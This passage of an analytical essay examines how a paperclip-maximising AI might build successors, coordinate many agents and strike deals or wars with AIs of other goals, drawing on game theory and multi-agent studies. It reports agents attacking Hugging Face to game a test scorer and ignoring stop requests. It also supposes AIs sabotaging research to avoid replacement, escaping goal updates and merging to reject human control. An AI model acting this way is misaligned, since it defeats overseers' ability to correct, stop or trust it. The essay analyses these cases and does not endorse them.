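The maximiser could rely on its subordinates being weak. Aaro Salosensaari, commenting on an essay by Neyer (2022), *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, suggested that an AI might avoid full copies and run a limited subroutine that can prove its goal is still compatible and will shut down when it has finished. He then asked whether this wasn't the human alignment problem again. It mostly isn't for a furnace controller, because a program that can only regulate temperature is no danger whatever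 its goal. But a guard that has to outwit an unknown enemy needs to be clever, so its goal matters a great deal.

Rivals could push an AI into building a successor that it doesn't trust. Salib compares this to an arms race, in which each side goes on because it expects the others to. He thinks AIs might escape the race more easily than people, because there may be only a few of them and they might be able to show each other their code. They might even sabotage human research by adding bugs or spoiling data, partly because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. But the threat of replacement could also encourage an AI to build a successor. If it expects its developers to replace it next year, it loses very little by building one now, even if the successor probably won't share its goal.

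### Tiling in another sense

A cautious maximiser might ask for a proof that its successor is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents of this kind in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* (2016) uses "tiling" to describe agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeated tiles, rather than agents that cover the universe. An AI could tile in this sense without leaving one computer, and an AI could cover a galaxy even if its successors changed their goal once and then kept the new one.

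Suppose the maximiser takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms $T$ that the action is harmless, meaning it won't reduce the number of paperclips. It would like to switch on a cleverer successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions in advance, because if it could work them all out it wouldn't need the successor. It knows only that the successor will have proved each action harmless. So it has to prove, in $T$, that any action $T$ proves harmless really is harmless.

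This looks like a modest request, but the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that no useful set of axioms can meet it. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$ is true", then $T$ already proves $X$. Let $X$ be the false claim that melting down every paperclip is harmless. The proof goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence $S$ that amounts to "if $T$ proves $S$, then melting is harmless". Gödel's methods allow sentences that refer to themselves like this.
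2. Suppose $T$ proves $S$. $T$ can also confirm that it has proved $S$. Putting the two together, $T$ proves that melting is harmless.
3. $T$ can follow step 2 itself, so it proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $T$ proves that melting is harmless".
4. Now let $T$ trust itself, by proving "if $T$ proves that melting is harmless, then it is". With step 3, $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then melting is harmless".
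5. But that is $S$. So $T$ has proved $S$, and by step 2 it proves that melting is harmless.

The same steps work for any action, so an agent that trusted $T$ completely could prove any action harmless, and its proofs would be worthless. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The agent therefore can't approve another agent for relying on $T$, even though it relies on $T$ itself every time it acts. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, applies even to an exact copy and to the agent's own later self, if they use the same axioms.

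One way round it is to give each successor weaker axioms. An agent with the axioms $T_{100}$, which include the assumption that $T_{99}$ is reliable, can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$, and so on. A hundred steps would be enough for the 69 doublings that put a probe at every star, but not for replacing worn-out guards over billions of years. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also devised a trick that keeps the sequence going indefinitely, though they say it only partly resolves the puzzle.

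Another way is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that the problem is much easier if the successor may think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular conclusions, instead of trusting every judgement the successor will ever make. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that some parts of its program are off limits. A maximiser could use a successor like this as an adviser at home, but a probe in a distant galaxy has to act without waiting for approval.

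More recent work changes what the agent has to prove or the logic it uses. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) finds that a basic version works if the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences like $S$, and offers two replacements that remain consistent.

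The obstacle disappears for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this and sketch the first theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning an action for every situation it might meet. If only its outward behaviour affects the outcome, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it can behave as the rewritten version would.

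Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since no real agent can settle every future choice in one calculation. An agent that chooses one action at a time may have reason to distrust itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button, has its memory wiped, and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and otherwise nothing. If $q$ is the probability it gives to having pressed green the first time, then on the second press green is worth $10q$ dollars and red $5(1-q)$. It presses red whenever $q$ is below one third, although it would do best to press green both times. They can prove that such an agent won't modify itself only by assuming that it never falls into traps of this kind, and they admit that this assumption is too strong.

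For a paperclip maximiser, the Löbian obstacle is less of a barrier than it appears. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the agents Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described aren't utility maximisers. It adds that any proof about the outside world starts from assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. The maximiser can't be certain about its successor, but it can still act if it knows how much risk is worth taking.

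### One per cent or ninety

Suppose a maximiser working alone would secure 1% of the reachable matter. A successor would secure 90%, but with probability $p$ it loses the goal and takes everything, including its maker's 1%, for something else. If the maximiser's goal is linear, building the successor is worth $0.9(1-p)$ and staying alone is worth 0.01. It builds if

$$0.9(1-p) > 0.01, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - \frac{1}{90} \approx 0.989$$

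A linear maximiser would go ahead even if the successor had a 98% chance of betraying it. Gans's paperclip AI refuses because in his model the loss is certain. With similar rewards and a 5% chance that the specialist would serve its maker, a linear maximiser would have switched it on.

The maximiser is more careful if its goal has diminishing returns. For the logarithmic goal in the table, suppose that all the reachable matter would make $10^{55}$ paperclips and that failure would leave one.

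| How the agent values paperclips | Value alone | Value if the successor succeeds | Builds if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share of matter used | 0.01 | 0.90 | 98.9% |
| By the square root of that share | 0.10 | 0.95 | 89.5% |
| By the logarithm of their number | 53 | 54.95 | 3.6% |
| No extra value beyond 1% of the matter | 1 | 1 | never builds |

The square root makes little difference, since building the successor is still worth more than nine times as much as staying alone. The logarithmic agent already has nearly all the value it could get, so it would act as Salib predicts unless it could make the successor fairly safe.

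The successor might also act against the old goal rather than ignore it. This doesn't matter to an agent that only counts paperclips, because it gets none either way. But suppose the maximiser also subtracts a point for every staple, and a failed successor would turn the same 90% of the matter into as many staples as it could have made paperclips. Failure is then worth −0.9, and the maximiser builds only if the risk is below 49.4%. If each staple subtracts ten times as much as a paperclip adds, the limit falls to 9%. If a failed successor instead let its maker keep the 1%, the maximiser would build it at any risk short of certainty.

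All these limits come from comparing building now with never building, but the maximiser can also wait. By Ord's figures, it would lose only 0.02% of the galaxies by waiting a million years. If the risk is 50% today, building now secures 45% of the matter on average. If a million years of research would reduce the risk to 40%, waiting secures 54%. Even a reduction of about 0.01 percentage points would make up for the delay. So a linear maximiser with no rivals would accept terrible odds if it had to, but it would first spend a very long time improving them.

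Rivals make waiting riskier. If another AI might take everything during that million years, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below about 17%. If the rival is certain to take the maximiser's 1% as well, the maximiser has nothing to lose, so it should build any successor that has some chance of keeping the goal.

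## Do many cooperating AIs achieve more than one?

A paperclip maximiser that trusts its workers can build any number of them, all sharing its final goal. It still has to decide whether a million small minds would make more paperclips than one large mind. The comparison is fair only if both options get the same metal and energy, since a million extra computers would help almost any project. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) recommends comparing a group with the best single agent that could run on the same total budget, and counting the group's messages against that budget. Language models read and write in word fragments called tokens, and a message of $m$ tokens uses about $2m$ tokens of the budget, because one agent writes it and another reads it.

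### What groups add

The oldest argument for groups is the division of labour. Suppose one machine can make 6 probes or 2 furnaces a day, another can make 2 probes or 6 furnaces, and a maximiser needs one furnace for every probe. If each machine splits its day to make equal numbers of both, it makes 1.5 of each, so the two machines produce 3 pairs a day. If each makes only the item it makes faster, they produce 6 pairs a day.

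The economist Friedrich Hayek gave another argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship has room to spare this week, and no central office could collect it all before it went out of date. A market can use this knowledge without collecting it in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. The problem would be far worse in a galaxy, where reports could take tens of thousands of years to reach a planner at the centre.

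Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think the usual picture of one huge mind is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better brains. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and bureaucracy made it possible to coordinate people for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

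This history is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. People had to form groups because they couldn't double the size of their own brains or copy what they knew into someone else's, but an AI may be able to do both.

But Evans and colleagues also claim that AI systems already think in groups, even when they appear to be alone. They rely on an experiment that two of them carried out with others, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and to ordinary models from the same families. Another AI model marked where the written reasoning resembled a conversation. After allowing for length, the researchers found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained questions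 followed by answers 35 percentage points more often than its ordinary counterpart's, and shifts of perspective 21 points more often. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. The conversational passages were also more common on harder problems.

They then looked for a causal link. In a smaller model, they strengthened an internal feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation, and the model's accuracy improved. They also trained small models on an arithmetic game, rewarding only correct answers and the right format, and the models' reasoning became more conversational. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early in the game training.

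Raising objections and answering them seems to help a model, but it's less clear that this makes the model a society. When DeepSeek-R1 proposes a word and then writes that it isn't a real word, this could be an argument between two perspectives or one system checking its work. Either way, a single network wrote both sides, and training rewarded it for a single thing. A paperclip maximiser could argue with itself in the same way.

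### One basement or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 about whether one AI could outgrow everyone else. The debate took place on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for.

Yudkowsky expected one AI, perhaps in somebody's basement, to become far more capable than anything else on Earth, and to do so in weeks or hours instead of years or decades. An AI that improved its own design would also get better at improving it. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, yet the differences between them were enough to put humans on the Moon. People can't edit their own brains or copy a skill from one head to another, but an AI could do both. It could also give each new discovery to all its parts at once, without having to bargain with them or pay them. Rivals built to a different design might be unable to use its discoveries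 even if they got hold of them.

Judging by the earlier shifts to farming and industry, Hanson agreed that growth might one day become very fast, with the world economy doubling every few weeks. But he doubted that one project could grow that fast alone. The first farmers and factory owners didn't take over the world, because other people copied and traded with them. He thought that intelligence consists mostly of a huge stock of knowledge and useful tricks, and that no small team could produce as many of these as everybody else put together. He imagined a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools will improve one another so quickly that it will soon outgrow the world economy, and asked why any investor should believe it. He also complained that futurists love to imagine self-sufficient space colonies and factories, although societies have depended more on trade as they have grown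 richer.

Part of the disagreement is about how growth depends on size. Take two AIs, one with a capacity of 1.1 and the other with a capacity of 1. If both grow by the same percentage every month, the first is always 10% ahead. But if an AI that doubles its capacity also doubles its percentage growth rate, its capacity $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{1}{1/x_0 - t}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting capacity. By the time the first AI reaches 1,000, the second has only reached about 11. A small lead then becomes decisive, unless the leader's discoveries leak and let the second AI keep up.

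Yudkowsky took up this question again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where the main unknown is how much more ability an AI gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. In 2014 Hanson replied to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the post *I Still Don't Get Foom*, saying he still saw no reason why one system would find improvements so much faster than the rest of the world. In 2017 they disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a program that became better than any human at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side because the program was simple and had learned without human games. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, while an economy needs many tools.

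Language models developed since then give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect. But anyone who has a model's file can copy it in full, which is the advantage over people that Yudkowsky had in mind. Neither side has a good measurement of how much more ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve itself.

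Hanson's point about trade matters most when an AI is small and the rest of the world knows much more than it does. A maximiser that had taken over the Solar System would have nobody left to trade with, but it could have an economy's worth of its own specialists.

### The part that nobody can share out

More workers speed up only the part of a job that they can divide. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967, and it is now called Amdahl's law. If a fraction $p$ of the work can be shared equally among $n$ agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

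$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

With 95% of the work shared among 1,000 agents, the speedup is $1/(0.05 + 0.00095) \approx 19.6$. Even a million agents couldn't quite make the job 20 times as fast, because one agent working alone on the remaining 5% takes a twentieth of the original time.

Agents also spend time talking to each other. *Avalon-M1* (2026) extends Amdahl's formula to include this, with each line of communication taking up a fraction $c$ of an agent's time. If everyone talks to everyone, each agent has $n-1$ lines and $1 - c(n-1)$ of its time left for work. In a reporting tree, where agents talk only to their superior and direct subordinates, the average agent has fewer than two lines and keeps $1 - 2c(n-1)/n$ of its time. The table shows the speed-up for the same job if each line takes 0.1% of an agent's time and nothing else goes wrong.

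| Agents | No communication | Reporting tree | Everyone talks to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| 500 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 1.0 |

A thousand agents who all talk to each other spend 99.9% of their time talking and together get no more done than one agent. In the tree, the average agent avoids this, but a manager with 999 direct subordinates would still have no time for anything but talking, so a large tree needs several layers.

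Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but a maximiser's job grows with the number of its workers. If 1,000 agents each take a separate asteroid, and 5% of the time still goes on steps that only one of them can do, then by Gustafson's law they convert about $0.05 + 0.95 \times 1000 \approx 950$ times as much rock as one agent would in the same time. Extra agents help less with inventing a better probe than with digging up asteroids, because some tests have to finish before anyone can design the next. The longest sequential step is the trip to another galaxy, which sending more probes doesn't shorten.

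### One against several at equal compute

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five language models writing software. Each job had 20 parts. In the version that was easiest to divide, 18 parts were independent of each other, and in the hardest, 16 depended on one another. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as one agent. When the agents divided up the work themselves, the median team was slower than one agent, at 0.88 times its speed. These teams overwrote each other's files, started on parts whose foundations didn't exist yet, and failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned parts. Even with assigned parts, the jobs that were hardest to divide took almost six times as many tokens for a 13% gain in speed. The one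 advantage of the self-organised teams was that they spent less time waiting for their slowest member.

A larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared the quality of results from single agents and four kinds of team, using equal amounts of computing, on six sets of tasks in 260 configurations. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent at financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. A team whose agents never consulted each other did 70.0% worse than one agent at planning in a game, where each step depends on the last, and every other kind of team did at least 39% worse. Mistakes multiplied about 17-fold in teams without contact and about 4-fold in teams with a coordinator that could catch them. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of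 the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in the results.

The best-known case of several agents outperforming one did not give both sides equal computing power. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The lead agent could divide the companies among its helpers, while the single agent slowly searched them one by one and failed. But Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while its single agents used only about 4 times as many. On a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the differences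 in performance. Anthropic's engineers concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. They also found that switching to a newer model improved performance more than doubling the number of tokens available to the old one, so using a better model may help more than adding agents.

There is a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win when the budgets match. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, let $C$ stand for everything a single agent can see, $Y$ for the correct answer, and $M$ for the messages that the members of a team pass on. The messages are summaries of $C$, and a summary can't contain information about the answer that the original lacked. In the notation of information theory,

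$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing tells you about another. An agent that sees everything could always write the summary for itself and then do whatever the team would have done, so at its best it can't do worse.

They checked this with four AI models and five team designs, on questions that require several linked facts. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

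| Thinking budget (tokens) | One agent | Best of the five team designs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The first row means little, since a model can hardly reason in 100 tokens. The single agent is ahead from 500 tokens upwards, but its lead almost vanishes with large budgets. Teams did better when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the background material with random ones. The random words easily confused a single agent, while a team working step by step could filter some of them out.

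Other studies have similar results. *PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies, in which the single model either had a matched budget or could attempt each question several times. The teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average, but only about 1 point lower in the comparisons that controlled the amount of thinking. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that, on web development jobs, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams.

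These results come from short computer tasks where one agent can see everything it needs, unlike the cases Hayek's argument is about. A maximiser can't fit every fact about a galaxy into $C$, so the inequality doesn't imply that it should do without local workers.

A group benefits from knowledge spread among its members only if it combines that knowledge, which current AI systems often fail to do. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, taken together, favoured the right one. For most models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups built from Anthropic's strongest model were right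 about 85% of the time. Human committees make the same mistake, because they tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

In the same work, a group of 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws and found 266, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but they had to stay in assigned areas, and about half of the group's finds were outside those areas. Within the assigned areas, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would catch more than using either alone.

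Better training could improve these results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork, where many had so far relied on elaborate written instructions. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments with five models, only the company's newest at the time often worked on the same files as its teammates and still got most of its changes accepted. Training can't remove the need to do some steps of a job in sequence, though, or the communication delays set by the speed of light.

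### Twelve hundred agents and a scorer

In July 2026, a large group of agents formed without anyone intending it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

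Many of these agents had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

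The agents soon divided up the work, with some specialising in a particular line of research and others in coordination. One long-running agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time.

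OpenAI reports that all this effort did not improve the agents' scores. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but it didn't. They also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much was a distraction.

The incident is good evidence that hundreds of similar agents with a narrow aim can organise themselves and pursue things nobody asked them to. They didn't need a shared final goal. Each had started with its own task, but a trick that fooled the scorer would have helped them all, and METR also noticed a general inclination to help their peers. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether a group is more productive than one agent, since nobody tested how far a single agent would get with the same amount of computing.

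It also shows a weakness of groups whose members are alike. When the attack began, 533 agents had already been in contact for several hours. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, and a false belief about the scorer kept the whole group busy. Anthropic's experiments showed the same uniformity in harmless settings. When 30 identical agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code.

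### Many workers, one goal

The two machines that make probes and furnaces double their output from three pairs to six by specialising. This gain depends on the machines' abilities, not on their owners' goals. A maximiser that owns both machines gets all six pairs. Two owners with different goals could also get six by trading, but they would first have to agree on how to divide the three extra pairs, and they might use up part of the gain guarding against each other. Specialisation is therefore a reason to have many workers, but not many goals. Evans and colleagues themselves describe an agent that copies itself, gives the copies different subtasks and recombines the results.

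Hayek's argument doesn't change this, because a maximiser can leave decisions to its local copies without giving them goals of their own. It could even use prices. If a kilogram of tin would yield ten extra paperclips at one furnace and three at another, then at an internal price of five paperclips per kilogram, the copy running the second furnace would send its tin to the first. In a human economy, prices also give people a reason to part with their tin, but the copies already have a reason because they share the goal of maximising the total number of paperclips.

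A world might still contain many goals, even if that is inefficient. If Hanson is right that no project will get far ahead of the others, AIs with different goals will develop side by side.

The best argument that having many goals makes a society more productive is that it brings variety. People who want different things try ideas that others would dismiss, while identical copies are likely to all miss the same ideas. A maximiser could get some of this variety by training its workers on different evidence or ordering half of them to argue against the other half. To get more, it would have to build minds that work differently from its own, which would make it harder to check that they really wanted paperclips. Nobody knows how much variety is worth to a maximiser. If a more varied workforce would make 10% more paperclips, a maximiser that values every extra paperclip equally should accept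 a risk of up to about 9% that the new workers turn on it and leave it with no paperclips.

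## Would AIs with different goals agree on what to build?

A maximiser may come across minds that don't want paperclips, either because some of its own workers have changed or because someone else built them. It can fight them for matter or make a deal. Writers on AI call one kind of deal a value handshake. In its simpler form, the AIs divide the territory and each builds what it likes on its own side. They can also go further and replace themselves with a single AI whose goal combines theirs.

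### Trade or merge

In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two companies that want to do the same. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce their contracts and deal with incomplete knowledge of each other. A merger avoids some of these problems, but for as long as the new company exists, its owners have to make sure that managers and staff serve the company and not themselves.

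AIs with different goals might merge by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own, then giving it all their information and property. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI had the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

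Minds that can't merge could each adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai pointed out that this might leave two groups with different goals, because no third party would remain to verify a change between them.

His later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, adds that merged AIs would need no laws to keep the peace among themselves. It also treats the ability to merge as part of what makes an AI competitive. This is awkward for developers who want an AI that people can shut down or alter, because such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that rejects human control. The AI they built together would have to either accept that control or reject it.

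The blogger Scott Alexander turned the idea into a story, which LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes. People build an AI that wants paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. If they fight, either might lose everything, both have to build weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and the winner may be too weak to resist a third party. The loser might also destroy the universe out of spite. If both know that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, they could instead rewrite themselves as one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander published the story on April Fool's Day, which Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* interprets as a way to keep plausible deniability.

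### Red, blue and purple

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war destroys lives and resources, so two states that could foresee its likely result should both do better by agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

Suppose one AI wants red paperclips and another wants blue ones. Both have linear goals, and neither gets anything from the other's colour. Red would win a war with a probability of 70% and blue with a probability of 30%. The winner takes everything, but the war destroys 20% of the matter. If each AI scores 1 for having all the original matter in its own colour, war is worth

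$$\text{red: } 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56 \qquad\qquad \text{blue: } 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$$

Any split that gives red between 0.56 and 0.76 of the matter is better for both sides than war. This range is 0.20 wide, which is the share that war would have destroyed. Fearon's argument assumes that neither side likes risk for its own sake, and a linear maximiser meets this condition because it is indifferent to risk. An AI with diminishing returns would accept a smaller share to avoid the risk of losing everything.

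They may be able to do better than a split. Suppose each AI counts a purple paperclip as 0.9 of one in its own colour.

| Outcome | Value to red | Value to blue |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 70% red, 30% blue | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| All purple | 0.90 | 0.90 |

This works because the goals overlap. If each AI counted a purple paperclip as only 0.6, red would get less from an all-purple universe than from the 70/30 split. They could still make three quarters of the matter purple and the rest red, which would give red the same 0.70 as the split and raise blue from 0.30 to 0.45. If purple counted for less than 0.5, both would do better by replacing the purple paperclips with equal numbers of red and blue ones. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks might have no compromise product like purple, unless both value some hybrid of the two.

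### What a weighted average would build

If Dai's successor took its weights from the odds of winning, it would maximise

$$W = 0.7\,U_{\text{red}} + 0.3\,U_{\text{blue}}$$

A unit of matter adds 0.7 to $W$ as red paperclips, 0.3 as blue ones, and $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.9$ as purple ones. So the successor makes everything purple, or everything red if purple isn't available, because matter adds more as red than as blue. If everything is red, Blue gets nothing, which is worse for it than the war. Alexander's 60-40 mix has the same problem. If a kilogram of metal makes as many thumbtacks as paperclips, an AI maximising a 60-40 average of the two linear goals would make only paperclips.

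Blue should therefore insist on a different formula. The AIs could write a quota for each colour into the successor's goal. They could have the successor draw lots once and adopt the red goal with 70% probability, which is worth as much to linear agents as a 70/30 split. Or the successor could maximise $U_{\text{red}}^{0.7} \times U_{\text{blue}}^{0.3}$. This product is zero if either parent gets nothing and, when red and blue are the only choices, it is highest at a 70/30 split.

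A plain average works better when different materials suit different products, which is one of the advantages Alexander had in mind. Suppose a kilogram from one asteroid makes 10 paperclips or 2 thumbtacks, and a kilogram from another makes 2 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If the successor weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4, a kilogram from the first asteroid scores 6 as paperclips or 0.8 as thumbtacks, and a kilogram from the second scores 1.2 as paperclips or 4 as thumbtacks. The successor therefore makes paperclips from the first and thumbtacks from the second, and neither parent has to negotiate a trade.

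The weights are meaningful only once the parents agree on units. An AI that scored each paperclip at 1,000 instead of 1 would behave the same way, but its goal would dominate the average. Dai added that if the parents also disagree about the facts, the successor has to average their beliefs as well as their goals.

### Mortal enemies?

The opposite view is that maximisers with different goals must eventually destroy each other, because a universe full of red paperclips has no room for blue ones. This would also apply to different versions of the same program. If an update is about to change an AI's goal from blue paperclips to red, the blue version gets nothing unless it escapes or attacks before its replacement is ready.

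Opposed goals alone don't make a fight worthwhile, though. Blue would rather have everything than 0.30, but war gives it only 0.24 on average. To expect a war, we need a reason why the AIs can't reach or keep a deal. Fearon examined three possible reasons: private information, the inability to make binding commitments, and stakes that nobody can divide.

Private information can make both sides too confident. If red puts its chance of winning at 70% and blue puts its chance at 60%, red won't accept less than 0.56 of the matter and blue won't accept less than 0.48, which adds up to 1.04, more than all the matter there is. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would agree on the odds, so if they disagree, one of them must know something that the other doesn't. Saying so may not convince the other side, because a bluffing agent would say the same thing. Before the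 Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew far better than Russia's how good the Japanese army was. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had announced it, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

Even a superintelligence can't predict the effect of a weapon it doesn't know about, and its rival has good reason to hide one. Superintelligences might therefore fight, although Alexander supposed that they could predict who would win and wouldn't need to. The AIs can also lie about what they want. Blue might pretend that purple paperclips are worthless to it and demand a large share of blue ones in return for peace.

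Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information is often a poor explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows how strong the other is. He blames their inability to commit to an agreement. In 1939, as Britain's leaders grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, they became less willing to offer it to him.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

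Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated meetings don't help, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

The red and blue AIs are in this position if striking first is a big enough advantage. Suppose war destroys 20% of the matter, and red has an 85% chance of winning if it attacks first but only a 55% chance if blue does. Red then needs at least $0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$ of the matter for peace to be better than a surprise attack, and blue needs at least $0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. These shares add up to more than 1, so no split gives both AIs enough. With the same losses from war, this happens whenever red's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes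 first than if blue does.

A change in strength over time can have the same effect. Suppose blue's chance of winning a war is 30% now but will rise to 60% once it finishes a new computer. If red fights today, it can expect a share of $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. If red waits, blue will be able to demand at least $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ from then on, which leaves red with at most 0.52. Blue would promise not to use its new strength, but it can't bind itself to that promise, so a patient red attacks now. In Powell's model, this happens when the expected loss of power, after allowing for the damage done by war, is greater than the share that war destroys. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. AIs that improve themselves at different speeds could face much larger shifts in power than European states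 did, and much sooner.

Even an AI whose strength never changes might fight to avoid having to keep guarding its border. Powell shows that states may prefer war if they expect to lose less by removing a threat than by deterring an attack over the long run. If guards use up 25% of the matter, a 70/30 split is worth $0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.525$ to red and 0.225 to blue, and both would be better off fighting. This is a strong reason for AIs to merge instead of dividing the territory, since a merged AI has no internal border to guard.

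Stakes that can't be divided are less of an obstacle. Fearon's example is the throne of Spain, which only one prince can occupy. Metal is much easier to share, but an AI might have a goal that can't be shared, such as a universe with no colour but red. Powell answers that the two sides could draw lots with the same odds as the war. The draw would be worth 0.70 to red and 0.30 to blue, and would save the matter that the war would have destroyed. But it would be hard to get the loser to accept the result, so this too is a problem of commitment.

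### Reading the code and building the successor

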